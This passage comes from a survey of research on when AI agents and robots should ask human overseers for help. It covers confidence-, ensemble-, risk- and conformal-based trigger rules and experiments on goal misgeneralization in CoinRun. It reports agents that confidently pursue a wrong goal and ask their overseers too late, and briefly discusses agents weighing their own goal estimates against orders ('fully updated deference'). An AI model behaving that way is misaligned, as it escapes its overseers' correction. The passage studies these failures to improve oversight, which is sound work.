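A KWIK learner answers only when its remaining hypotheses agree. In the tank example, if its hypotheses include both "tank type" and "brightness", a bright picture of an American tank makes them disagree, so the learner asks. If they include only brightness, the learner confidently gives the wrong label. Taylor and colleagues say that an ideal learner would also flag patterns that none of its hypotheses can model, but they had no efficient method for this. An existing variant of KWIK can handle some missing hypotheses, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, even for simple linear rules.

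Milli and colleagues devised a simple test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders and checks, for each one separately, whether any set of preferences would make it the best choice. If the model contains the right features, almost every order should pass. If too many fail, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. With ten trial orders, a robot using the test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

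Carey describes a fault that this kind of test cannot detect. Suppose the robot's software treats two actions as one, and the robot performs the worse of the two whenever it chooses that action. The person always picks the better one. The robot records each of her choices as the action it predicted, so it scores its predictions as perfect and continues to perform the worse action indefinitely.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, tested real people with a robot arm. Their robot estimates the rationality parameter β together with the person's goal, instead of fixing β in advance. A known goal that explains the person's movements gets a high β. If no known goal explains them, the movements look nearly random under every goal, and β is low for all of them. They call β the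 robot's situational confidence. In the case of the ten strange actions that H1 predicted at 2% each, a low β would warn that the robot's hypotheses may all be wrong, which an ordinary posterior would not do.

Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's hypotheses covered efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, the robot had high confidence in the right goal in ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which its hypotheses did not cover, it had low confidence in every goal.

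The test failed when the researchers changed the starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was the reason. The test could also raise a false alarm. People asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured moving it down at once, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt. The goal became clear when the robot used all twelve demonstrations together.

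For corrections, the robot needs a quicker calculation. It compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features in its model by the same amount. A straight push downwards is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table. If someone twists the cup upright and it happens to move down as well, the downward movement leaves most of the effort unexplained, so β is low. In recordings from twelve more people, β was significantly higher for corrections that the robot's features could explain.

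Another twelve participants corrected the arm while it was learning. When they corrected the angle of the cup and the robot's hypotheses did not include angle, estimating β led to significantly smaller errors than the standard method, which learned from every push as if its hypotheses could explain it. When the hypotheses included the relevant feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unwanted learning when the robot estimated β, although they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The study was small, and ten of the twelve participants had a technical background.

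The robot improved by discounting corrections it could not explain. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in shared tasks it could stop and ask for clarification instead, but their user study did not test this. Asking would matter for the tasting menu, because if the manager crosses it off the order and the assistant ignores a correction it cannot explain, it will order the menu again next time. Estimating β could even make an agent ask less, because an agent that considers a person's choices nearly random will expect to learn little from her answers. The designers would need a separate rule that makes the agent ask when its confidence is low.

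Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people choose. The richer the set of goals, the more likely it is that one of them will fit any single correction by accident. A richer set is therefore less likely to lack the person's goal, but if that goal is missing, the robot needs many varied examples to notice.

### Do imitators have the same problem?

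The pessimistic imitator also needs the true hypothesis to be on its list, and it fails on the tasting menu in the same way. With a cut-off of 1%, it drops H2 after the ten strange actions and keeps only H1. If H1 predicts that the manager would order the menu, the imitator orders it without asking. Carey's robot, which cannot tell two actions apart, would have the same problem if it were an imitator.

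The other problems affect imitators less. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof starts from a machine that already predicts the person perfectly, and such a machine is a perfect imitator. It does not need to know her discount factor or separate her goals from her errors, although it will copy the errors. Fully updated deference is also less of a threat, because an imitator has no estimate of her goal to weigh against her orders. If it has learned how she reacts when someone tells her to stop, it reacts the same way.

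Gaps in the hypotheses are also easier to detect in an imitator, because it predicts actions, and anyone can compare those with what the person does. If designers saw that it had given each of her last ten choices a probability of 2%, they would know something was wrong without any theory of what she wanted. Taylor and colleagues see promise in a machine that does what a trusted person would do after time to think. Like Christiano, though, they suspect that copying a person at a hard task, such as designing a jet engine, may be harder than learning the task itself.

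Both kinds of agent need fresh evidence to discover a gap, and an agent that has stopped asking gets none unless the person steps in. To find the gap on its own, it would have to keep asking some questions whose answers it thinks it knows. Suppose the assistant checks one lunch in a hundred with the manager, chosen at random, and tax inspectors come to one lunch in a thousand. On average, it would book 100,000 lunches before it checked one that inspectors were attending.

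## What signals have been used to decide when to ask?

A trigger rule determines at each moment whether an agent asks or acts. Most rules compute a number from the current situation, such as the agent's uncertainty about its next action, and the agent asks when that number crosses a threshold. Roboticists developed many of these rules to reduce the labelling work that DAgger requires.

### Low confidence in the chosen action

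The easiest signal to compute is the probability that the agent assigns to its preferred action. The agent asks when this probability falls below a threshold. If the designers set the threshold at 80%, a lunch assistant that prefers the café with a probability of 55% asks the manager. A network that chooses among a few actions already produces these probabilities, so the rule adds almost no computation.

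Chernova and Veloso's Confidence-Based Autonomy, a system for teaching robots from the late 2000s, used a rule of this kind. When the robot was unsure, it stopped, asked the person for an action, carried it out and continued. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues) reports that the system set its threshold at three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations. Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) found in *Active Imitation Learning* that this automatic threshold did not always work and depended heavily on the first demonstrations the learner received.

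An uncertain agent may also ask when no answer can help. Judah and colleagues give the example of a program learning to balance a bicycle. Even once a crash is unavoidable, a standard method for choosing informative questions still tends to ask what to do, which wastes the person's time.

### Disagreement, and a person who steps in

A single network can be confidently wrong, so EnsembleDAgger, a system by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, trains several networks and measures how much their actions differ. In Kelly and colleagues' version for a car, each network proposes a steering angle and a speed. The car's doubt is

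*d* = √(*v*₁² + *v*₂²)

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances of the two outputs across the networks. The car has to run every network at every step. EnsembleDAgger lets the learner act only while its doubt is below a threshold, but its designers gave no method for choosing that threshold.

Kelly and colleagues used human takeovers to set a threshold for the learner's uncertainty. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the learner drive, takes the wheel when the car seems to be in danger, and keeps control until the car is safe. The program records the learner's uncertainty at each takeover. The threshold is the average of these values over the last quarter of the takeovers, when the learner is closest to its final form.

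The researchers tested the threshold in simulation by starting the car at points with parked cars less than 8 metres ahead. When its doubt at the start was below the threshold, it had 0.6 collisions per kilometre and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre. When its doubt was above the threshold, the figures were 7.5 and 12.1. This is good evidence that disagreement can identify dangerous situations on a familiar kind of road. However, the researchers used the threshold only to evaluate the trained driver and left its use as a trigger for future work.

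Letting the person decide when to step in also improved the training data. The version of DAgger in the comparison switched control between the person and the learner at random, which can feel like a delay in the steering and make people overcorrect. In tests with a real car and simulated obstacles, the clone left the road six times and hit one obstacle, DAgger's learner left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's learner stayed on the road and hit nothing. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had little data from the real car. The method requires a person who watches constantly and can react quickly.

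### Predicted error, novelty and risk

Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho developed SafeDAgger for self-driving cars. It trains a second model to predict how far the learner's action will be from the overseer's, and the learner hands over control when the predicted difference is too large. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) object in *ThriftyDAgger* that the same difference can be harmless while a robot's gripper moves through empty space but serious while it is grasping something.

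Their own robot asks for help in two cases. One is novelty, which it measures by the disagreement among several networks. The other is risk, which can be high even in a familiar situation, for example when the robot has to thread a ring over a peg:

Risk(*s*, *a*) = 1 − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *Q* is an estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task after action *a* in situation *s*, with later success counting for less. The robot learns *Q* from its own attempts and the person's, so it must be able to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

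The user chooses a budget, such as asking on 1% of steps, and the program sets the novelty and risk thresholds at the levels that 1% of the robot's past situations exceeded. Because the budget applies to each test separately, the robot can ask on nearly 2% of steps in total. In the main experiment, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

The robot uses separate thresholds to decide when the help ends. It takes over again only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its current risk is below the median risk of its past situations. Because the risk threshold for ending help is much lower than the one for starting it, control does not keep switching back and forth.

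Hoque and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. All the learners began with 30 demonstrations. LazyDAgger is a variant of SafeDAgger that encourages longer periods of help. The middle columns are averages over successful training runs, and the last column is the trained robot's success rate without help.

| Method | What starts the help | Periods of help per run | Human actions per run | Successes in 100 trials |
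|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Nothing | – | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted error | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted error | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | The person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | Novelty | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | Risk | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger's robot succeeded most often, but it also received more than twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger's. Some of its advantage may come from having more data rather than asking at better moments.

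Which method is less work for the person depends on how much time each interruption takes away. Hoque and colleagues define the burden as *C* × (*L* + *I*), where *C* is the number of interruptions, *L* is the time lost in switching and *I* is the number of actions the person takes per interruption. Using the figures in the table, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than SafeDAgger if the person loses more than about eight steps to switching at each interruption.

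In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game, which they had to stop whenever a robot needed help. The robots averaged 22.1 interruptions and 3.0 completed tasks with SafeDAgger, 10.0 and 5.1 with LazyDAgger, and 7.9 and 9.2 with ThriftyDAgger. Participants also found 33.0 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, against 20.9 with LazyDAgger, the next best.

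With HG-DAgger, the participants watched all three robots and had no game to play, yet the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. They reported more frustration and mental effort with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with the other two methods. Hoque and colleagues suggest that watching three robots at once was too difficult. If so, a method that works well with one car and one attentive driver may not work when one person supervises several robots.

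The researchers also had a surgical robot route a cable around four pegs, using only camera images. In 15 attempts, the clone never succeeded, HG-DAgger's learner succeeded 10 times, and ThriftyDAgger's succeeded 12 times. When the latter two could ask for help during the test, both succeeded every time.

### Two teachers who are both right

Rules based on uncertainty can fail when more than one action is good. Nguyen and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers*, describe a situation in which teacher A always recommends action 1 and teacher B always recommends action 2, and both actions are equally good. A learner that copies both teachers perfectly gives each action a probability of one half. If it asks whenever it is uncertain, it will ask about this situation forever.

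The learner has mistaken aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic uncertainty, like an assistant that asks every day about noodles and pizza. A rule based on predicted error has the same fault, because whichever action the learner picks, one of the teachers would have picked the other action.

Measuring only epistemic uncertainty would solve the problem in principle, but Nguyen and Daumé found that this took a lot of computation. Their program had to average over many possible versions of the learner and, for each version, over many possible teachers. With too few samples, the estimate rose during training because it picked up the disagreement between the teachers. It fell during training, as epistemic uncertainty should, only when they used about 50 samples.

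Their alternative is to ask when the learner is not making progress toward the goal. After each practice run, the program checks, for every step, whether the learner went on to reach the goal or at least halve its distance from it. If so, the program labels that step "continue", and otherwise "ask". A second network learns to predict these labels. If both teachers' actions lead to the goal, the learner can choose either without asking.

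In a small grid where every route reached the goal, the best policy was never to ask. This method was the only one tested that learned that policy with every kind of teacher. The researchers also tested learners that followed written directions through photographs of real homes. The first two columns show how often the learner asked, and the last two show how often it stopped within three metres of the goal.

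| Rule for asking | Asked, one consistent teacher | Asked, one random teacher | Succeeded, consistent teacher | Succeeded, random teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always (DAgger) | 100% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.1% |
| Total uncertainty about the action | 27.1% | 39.0% | 29.6% | 29.8% |
| Predicted error | 29.0% | 31.1% | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| Predicted lack of progress | 27.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% | 34.6% |

With the random teacher, the learner that asked when uncertain asked many more questions without any clear gain in success. The rule based on progress avoided this, but its advantage over the rule based on predicted error was small. It also requires more from the teachers, which were computer programs in these tests, because they must report how far the learner is from the goal each time it asks. This is easy to measure when a robot has to reach a kitchen, but hard when it has to satisfy a lunch guest.

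### Rules with a guarantee on the number of questions

A learner can sometimes prove that it does not need to ask. For example, if the manager sends guests by taxi to any restaurant beyond a fixed distance, the assistant can use binary search to find the cut-off among 1,000 restaurants with ten questions, then work out the other answers.

This idea is harder to use in a task with many steps, because the learner does not know which situations the overseer would reach. Asking her for every action along the way would show this, but it would take as many answers as ordinary demonstrations. Judah and colleagues instead have the learner ask about the starting situations, run what it has learned in a simulator to find out which situations come next, and then ask about those.

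They proved that a learner that applies the same policy at every step can need on the order of *T* log(*T*³/ε) answers instead of *T*³/ε, where *T* is the number of steps and ε is the total reward it may lose. With a hundred steps and a loss of at most one point, that is about 1,400 answers instead of a million, ignoring constants. The result holds only if the set of possible policies and the situations are favourable, as with the taxi rule. In the worst case, the method can need *T* times as many answers as copying recordings. The overseer must also always give the same answer in the same situation.

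Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, allow for an overseer who answers partly at random. In selective sampling, cases arrive one at a time and the learner decides for each whether to pay for an answer. Their learner computes two numbers. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely actions. The other number, Δ, is the largest difference between the learner's current model and any other model that fits the earlier answers about as well. With two actions, the learner asks when

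margin ≤ Δ

Suppose the assistant estimates that the manager would choose the café 60% of the time and the noodle bar 40%, a margin of 0.2. If every model that fits her answers gives a margin within 0.05 of that, she favours the café under all of them, so the assistant does not ask. If some models give margins that differ from the estimate by 0.3, she might favour the noodle bar, so the assistant asks.

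This rule tolerates randomness as long as the overseer has a clear favourite. If she has none, the margin is close to zero and the learner keeps asking. Sekhari and colleagues' limit on the number of questions therefore includes a count of the cases in which she is almost indifferent. In a task with many steps, the count covers only situations she would reach by always taking her favourite action. For example, a driving instructor's uncertainty about what to do in a skid does not matter if her preferred driving never leads to one.

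They also proved that asking can be essential with such an overseer. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed by a learner that has only recordings doubles with each additional step. If the overseer takes her intended action 75% of the time, only about one recording in 5,600 follows the intended route for 30 steps, so the recordings contain little information about the end of that route. Foster and colleagues found that asking has no advantage in the worst case, but their result was for an overseer who always does the same thing.

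In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the learner improved more slowly than one trained with DAgger but asked far fewer questions. Computing Δ exactly is impractical for neural networks, so the researchers approximated it. The guarantee therefore does not strictly apply to the program they tested.

### Asking when more than one option remains

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's confidence into a set of plausible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set includes the right one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it in *Robots That Ask For Help* to build KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and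 the model gives each option a probability. If exactly one option passes a threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The threshold comes from past cases in which the developers know the right answer. Suppose the lunch assistant has nine such cases and gave the manager's actual choice these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

The designers want the set to include the right answer at least 80% of the time. They rank the probabilities from the *N* cases from highest to lowest. For an allowed error rate ε, the threshold is the probability in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is position 8, where the probability is 0.30, so the assistant keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If it gives the café 0.55 and the noodle bar 0.35, both remain, so it asks. If it gives the café 0.80, only the café remains,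 so it books a table.

The guarantee follows from how the new case ranks against the nine old ones. If all ten come from the same source, the probability the assistant assigns to the new case's correct answer is equally likely to land in any of ten positions among theirs, and only two of those positions are below 0.30. The guarantee holds even if the assistant's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model has to ask more often. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 old cases.

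For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues treat each whole task as one case and record the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. In their experiments, the robots needed 10% to 24% less help than with the other methods tested. The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly.

An 80% guarantee is an average over all cases. If one guest in ten is vegan, the assistant could leave out the right restaurant for every vegan and still meet the guarantee. It would also ask about noodles and pizza every day, since each has a probability of one half and passes the threshold. Ren and colleagues describe a version for tasks with several acceptable answers, but the designers have to record which answers are acceptable.

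The argument about rank fails under distribution shift. Suppose the company begins to host foreign delegations, and the assistant gives the right restaurant less than 0.30 for half of them. The set then misses the right restaurant for half of the delegations, although the threshold has not changed. In some of those cases the set contains only one restaurant, which is wrong, and the assistant books it without asking.

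### Adjusting the threshold during use

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, let the robot adjust its uncertainty as it receives answers. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each action the robot plans. When the interval is too wide, the robot asks. After each answer, it updates the width *q*:

new *q* = *q* + (γ/*p*)(miss − α)

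"Miss" is 1 if the person's action was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside. α is the target error rate, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and *p* is the probability of receiving an answer at that step. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 and an answer at every step, the interval widens by 0.9 after a miss and narrows by 0.1 after a hit, so it settles where one answer in ten is a miss. If answers come only half the time, each adjustment is twice as large.

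Zhao and colleagues tested a robot arm that had learned to wipe a board in a straight line. When the person switched to a zigzag, the robot's intervals widened, and it asked more often and learned the new movement faster than with EnsembleDAgger. The networks in an ensemble may still make similar predictions after the person changes her mind, because they all learned from the same old recordings.

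This guarantee holds even when new cases do not resemble old ones, but it covers only the long-run average. If errors can reach 10 cm, γ is 0.5 cm and the person answers at every step, the formula allows a miss rate of up to 31% over the first hundred steps, against a target of 10%. The rate is certain to be within one percentage point of the target only after 2,100 steps. The robot also has to be wrong before its interval widens. If it is confident and does not ask, it learns of a change only when the person steps in, so the method cannot prevent an irreversible first mistake.

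### Showing the plan along with the question

Some robots from 2025 and 2026 give the overseer more information when they ask. Merker and colleagues' robot names the feature it is unsure about. The robot in *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025) shows the person what it plans to do, and the person can approve the plan, demonstrate a better one, or relabel it. For example, if the robot was told to insert a red bolt but plans to pick up a yellow one, the person can relabel the plan as a correct response to a request for a yellow bolt and save it.

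These replies also show how often the robot's plans are wrong at each level of uncertainty, and the program adjusts its threshold accordingly. Under ThriftyDAgger's budget, the robot asks at about the same rate however good it has become. With the Delft method, the user can instead choose what share of the bad plans the robot should ask about, limit how often it asks about good plans, or set a minimum success rate.

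To estimate these rates, the robot needs to know about mistakes it made with confidence, so it also asks some questions at random. If *x* is the share of bad plans above the threshold and *r* is the rate of random questions, the share that the person sees is

*x* + *r*(1 − *x*)

In the simulated tasks, the target was to catch 90% of bad plans and *r* was 20%, so the threshold had to catch 87.5%. Out of 200 bad plans, the threshold would catch 175, and random questions would catch 5 of the remaining 25. At this rate, the random questions take up a lot of the person's time.

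Luijkx and colleagues trained simulated robots on four packing and sorting tasks. With 300 demonstrations, the new method matched or outperformed SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, and the teacher had to demonstrate far fewer actions. The gains were clearest for objects that the training instructions had not included. The robot had sometimes picked up these objects by mistake, and relabelling turned the mistakes into useful examples. A real robot arm also learned to insert bolts of four colours into seven positions on a model engine. Late in its training, most of the 150 demonstrations were approvals of its own plans.

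The method works best when the robot chooses among ready-made skills, such as grasping and placing, because a person has time to check each plan. It does not suit steering a car. In the simulated tasks, the program needed at least 15 known failures to set its threshold, a reasonable requirement for misplaced bolts but not for accidents that must never happen. Luijkx and colleagues have not yet studied how much mental effort it takes to check the plans.

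## Why do trained agents ask too late?

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can stay confident and skilful while it pursues that goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization. Most trigger rules can miss this failure because they depend on the agent becoming less confident, or meeting something unfamiliar, before it makes a mistake.

### The runner and the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the failure with CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent that simply ran right earned as much reward as one that looked for the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places,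 the trained agent still ran right and generally collected the coin only when it was in the way.

The reward was correct throughout. The training levels just contained no case that distinguished the coin from the right-hand end.

The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin did not discernibly change it. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different wrong goals.

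Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels largely fixed the problem. But 2% was too few in two of the three maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), where ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the right one. To see why, suppose a level is worth at most one point and 1% of the training levels distinguish the two goals. An agent with the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training stops within 0.02 points of the best possible average score, it can end with that agent.

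Their remedy is a second program that keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In a game about a mouse looking for cheese, every version of this method produced the right goal when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels. In a harder game with keys and chests, the most flexible version did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the shortfall from experience. The method also works only if developers can train on distinguishing levels. When they cannot, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to agents that ask an expert.

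### Help that comes at the wall

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking could help the CoinRun agent. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end and another, the overseer, on levels with the coin placed anywhere. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin placed anywhere. Whenever a rule triggered a request for help, it took the overseer's action for that step.

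Five of the rules used the agent's action probabilities: the probability of the most likely action, the probability of the action the agent picked, the raw network scores behind each of these, and the entropy of the whole distribution. The researchers set the thresholds from the training levels. A threshold that 20% of training steps would have crossed made the agent ask on about 20% of steps in the new levels, and other thresholds matched just as closely. Moving the coin therefore seems to have had little effect on the agent's overall confidence.

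The agent collected the coin more often with each of the five rules than without help, even when it asked very rarely. No rule was significantly better than the others. But the agent rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of a level. It made most of its requests at the far wall, where the coin used to be, and by then it had usually made its mistake.

The researchers then tried two rules based on anomaly detection, which scores how unusual an observation is compared with those from training. One rule used the raw image of the game. The other used the agent's features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network, from which it computes its action probabilities. The feature-based rule clearly outperformed the five earlier rules, while the image-based rule was only barely better than them.

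Random asking did significantly better than the five confidence rules and about as well as anomaly detection. Trinh and colleagues suspect that it did well because random questions come throughout the level. Suppose there are ten steps in which the overseer could still steer the agent towards the coin. An agent that asks at random on 10% of steps has a 65% chance of asking at least once in that time, whereas one that asks only at the wall has no chance.

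### What the agent's features leave out

To find out how much better a rule could be, the researchers trained two reference rules by reinforcement learning on the new levels themselves, with the overseer present. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires the test conditions in advance. Both reference rules did far better than all the others, including random asking, but they asked in different places:

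| What the reference rule saw | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

With the first rule, the agent consistently asked when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. With the second, the coin did not affect when the agent asked, and it tended to ask near ledges, where it has to decide whether and how far to jump. Many of the coins were on ledges, so an overseer who took over there often landed on a coin.

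Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. During training, the agent could earn every reward without distinguishing a coin from the background. If two images produce the same features, any rule computed from those features gives them the same score, whether it measures confidence, entropy or novelty. Similarly, a lunch assistant trained on a hundred guests without special dietary needs might learn to ignore the dietary notes. It would then fail to distinguish a vegan guest from any other and would be as confident as usual.

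The diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on how one trained rule behaved rather than on a direct search of the network for information about the coin. It also does not explain the whole failure. The second reference rule used the same features and did much better than the practical rules, so the features did contain information about when help would be useful. The practical rules could not find that information without practice on the new levels.

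The diagnosis also need not hold for every agent with the wrong goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had learned to go to the top right corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. Several channels in its network still tracked the cheese's position. A trigger rule could in principle use such channels, but its designers would have to know that the cheese matters.

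Access to the raw image does not guarantee good timing either. The anomaly detector that used the image hardly helped, even though the coin was visible in it. A coin takes up very few pixels, and the scenery and monsters also vary from level to level. A detector needs some indication of which differences matter, and the theory of asking for help assumes that the agent has one, in the form of a reliable measure of similarity.

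Image classifiers have the same weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector could use its features to recognise pictures of dogs as new. A standard detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped heavily.

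Li and colleagues also tested larger networks trained on a thousand categories. They gave a simple classifier the networks' features for labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with this unrealistic advantage, the classifier could not clearly separate the two kinds on the harder data sets. The researchers argue that larger models and ensembles do not solve the problem, because nothing in training leads the network to learn what makes an unfamiliar object different.

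The reason the CoinRun agent became unsure at the wall is less clear. One interpretation from Trinh and colleagues is that it detects that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) similarly proposes that detectors in image recognition respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. But the agent could not detect that a coin was missing if it does not represent coins. A simpler explanation is that touching the coin ended every training level, so the agent had almost no practice standing by the wall with the level still running.

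### Choosing a trigger rule without the test conditions

Even a good type of rule needs a threshold, and the best threshold depends on conditions the designers have not yet seen. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, suggest a rehearsal in which the trained agent plays the overseer and a weakened copy of it plays the agent:

| Role | In actual use | In the rehearsal |
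|---|---|---|
| Agent | The trained agent | A weakened copy |
| Overseer | An expert the agent has never worked with | The trained agent |
| Tasks | New tasks | The training tasks |

The designers try each candidate rule in the rehearsal and keep the one that scores best. The score is the reward for the task minus a penalty for each step the overseer controls. Since users differ in how much they mind being asked, the researchers averaged the results over a range of penalties. At the largest penalty, an agent that left everything to the overseer would score about zero.

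For the games, the weakened copy had half as much training as the original. For the robot tasks, it learned from 10 demonstrations instead of 100. Ideally, the copy should do as badly on the training tasks as the real agent will do on the new ones, so the designers need a rough estimate of the agent's performance there. The researchers accepted a copy if its score on the training tasks was at most half the original's score on those tasks and at most five times the original's score on the new ones. They left out environments where they could not meet both conditions, and the rehearsal had worked poorly in many of those.

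Danesh and colleagues used this procedure in YRC-Bench, a set of 19 environments made up of 3 grid puzzles, 11 video games and 5 simulated robot tasks. (YRC stands for "yield and request control", since the agent also decides when to take control back.) They compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 individual rules. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a frequency chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

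The best practical rule often scored far below a reference rule trained on the test conditions. In a task where a robot packs pairs of objects into boxes, the best practical rule scored 0.73 and the weakest reference rule scored 0.83. The gaps were wider in the other four robot tasks. Practical rules came close to the reference in three environments, including a grid with deadly lava where the agent's confidence fell near the edge.

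Danesh and colleagues also tested which part of the procedure caused the poor results. Replacing the rehearsal with a trial under the real test conditions made little difference except in CoinRun and one other game. Replacing the candidate rules with the reference rules substantially improved results in 10 of the 19 environments. They conclude that the main weakness is the simplicity of the candidate rules, most of which compare a single number with a threshold. However, the reference rules had also been trained on the test tasks with the real overseer, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain a more complex rule could achieve without that training.

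The results support the earlier diagnosis. In 15 of the 19 environments, reference rules that used the raw observation did better than those that used only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. An agent trained only to act alone apparently does not develop a clear internal signal of when it needs help.

YRC-Bench's version of CoinRun trains the agent on easy levels and tests it on hard ones, which mainly tests skill and does not repeat the experiment with the moved coin. The rehearsal has a similar limitation, because a clumsy, weakened copy does not resemble a competent agent with the wrong goal. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, running right is correct in every rehearsal, so no rule can gain reward by asking about a coin in the middle.

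### Asking about the goal before acting

Designers can look for rival goals that fit the agent's training and ask the overseer which one is right, instead of waiting for the agent to become unsure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in *CoinRun* with an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Such methods search for explanations that agree on the labelled examples but disagree on new, unlabelled ones.

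Their agent first learned from ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. From these recordings, the algorithm produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. A person could look at one typical image of success for each goal and choose between them. After this single answer, the agent practised on the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

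The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals equally | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one answer | 71.7% |

The standard agent did only slightly better than one that blindly moved right, and Armstrong and colleagues think this may just be because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. About half of the ACE agent's improvement over standard training came from pursuing both goals at once, before the person answered. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin.

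The final agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong. The result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary and the paper does not explain how the algorithm generates the candidate goals. The method also needs safe access to the new conditions beforehand. If the coin had been at the end of all 50 unlabelled levels, they would not have distinguished the two goals.

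### From small games to larger systems

In a small game like CoinRun, researchers can move one object and nothing else, then repeat the test thousands of times. They can also train a reference rule on the test conditions to see how much improvement is possible. CoinRun is therefore good evidence that an agent can be competent, wrong and confident at once, and that a rule based on its confidence will then prompt it to ask too late.

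The games provide less evidence about the burden of asking. The overseers in CoinRun and YRC-Bench were programs that answered at once, however often the agent asked. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, each answer covered a single step and the agent did not learn from it, so it could need the same help again in the next level.

They also cannot show how common the failure is elsewhere. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected examples from several kinds of system in *Goal Misgeneralization*, but they acknowledge that they designed many of these examples to produce the failure. An agent that has only played CoinRun has little reason to represent a coin, while a model trained on much of the internet probably represents many things its current task does not require.

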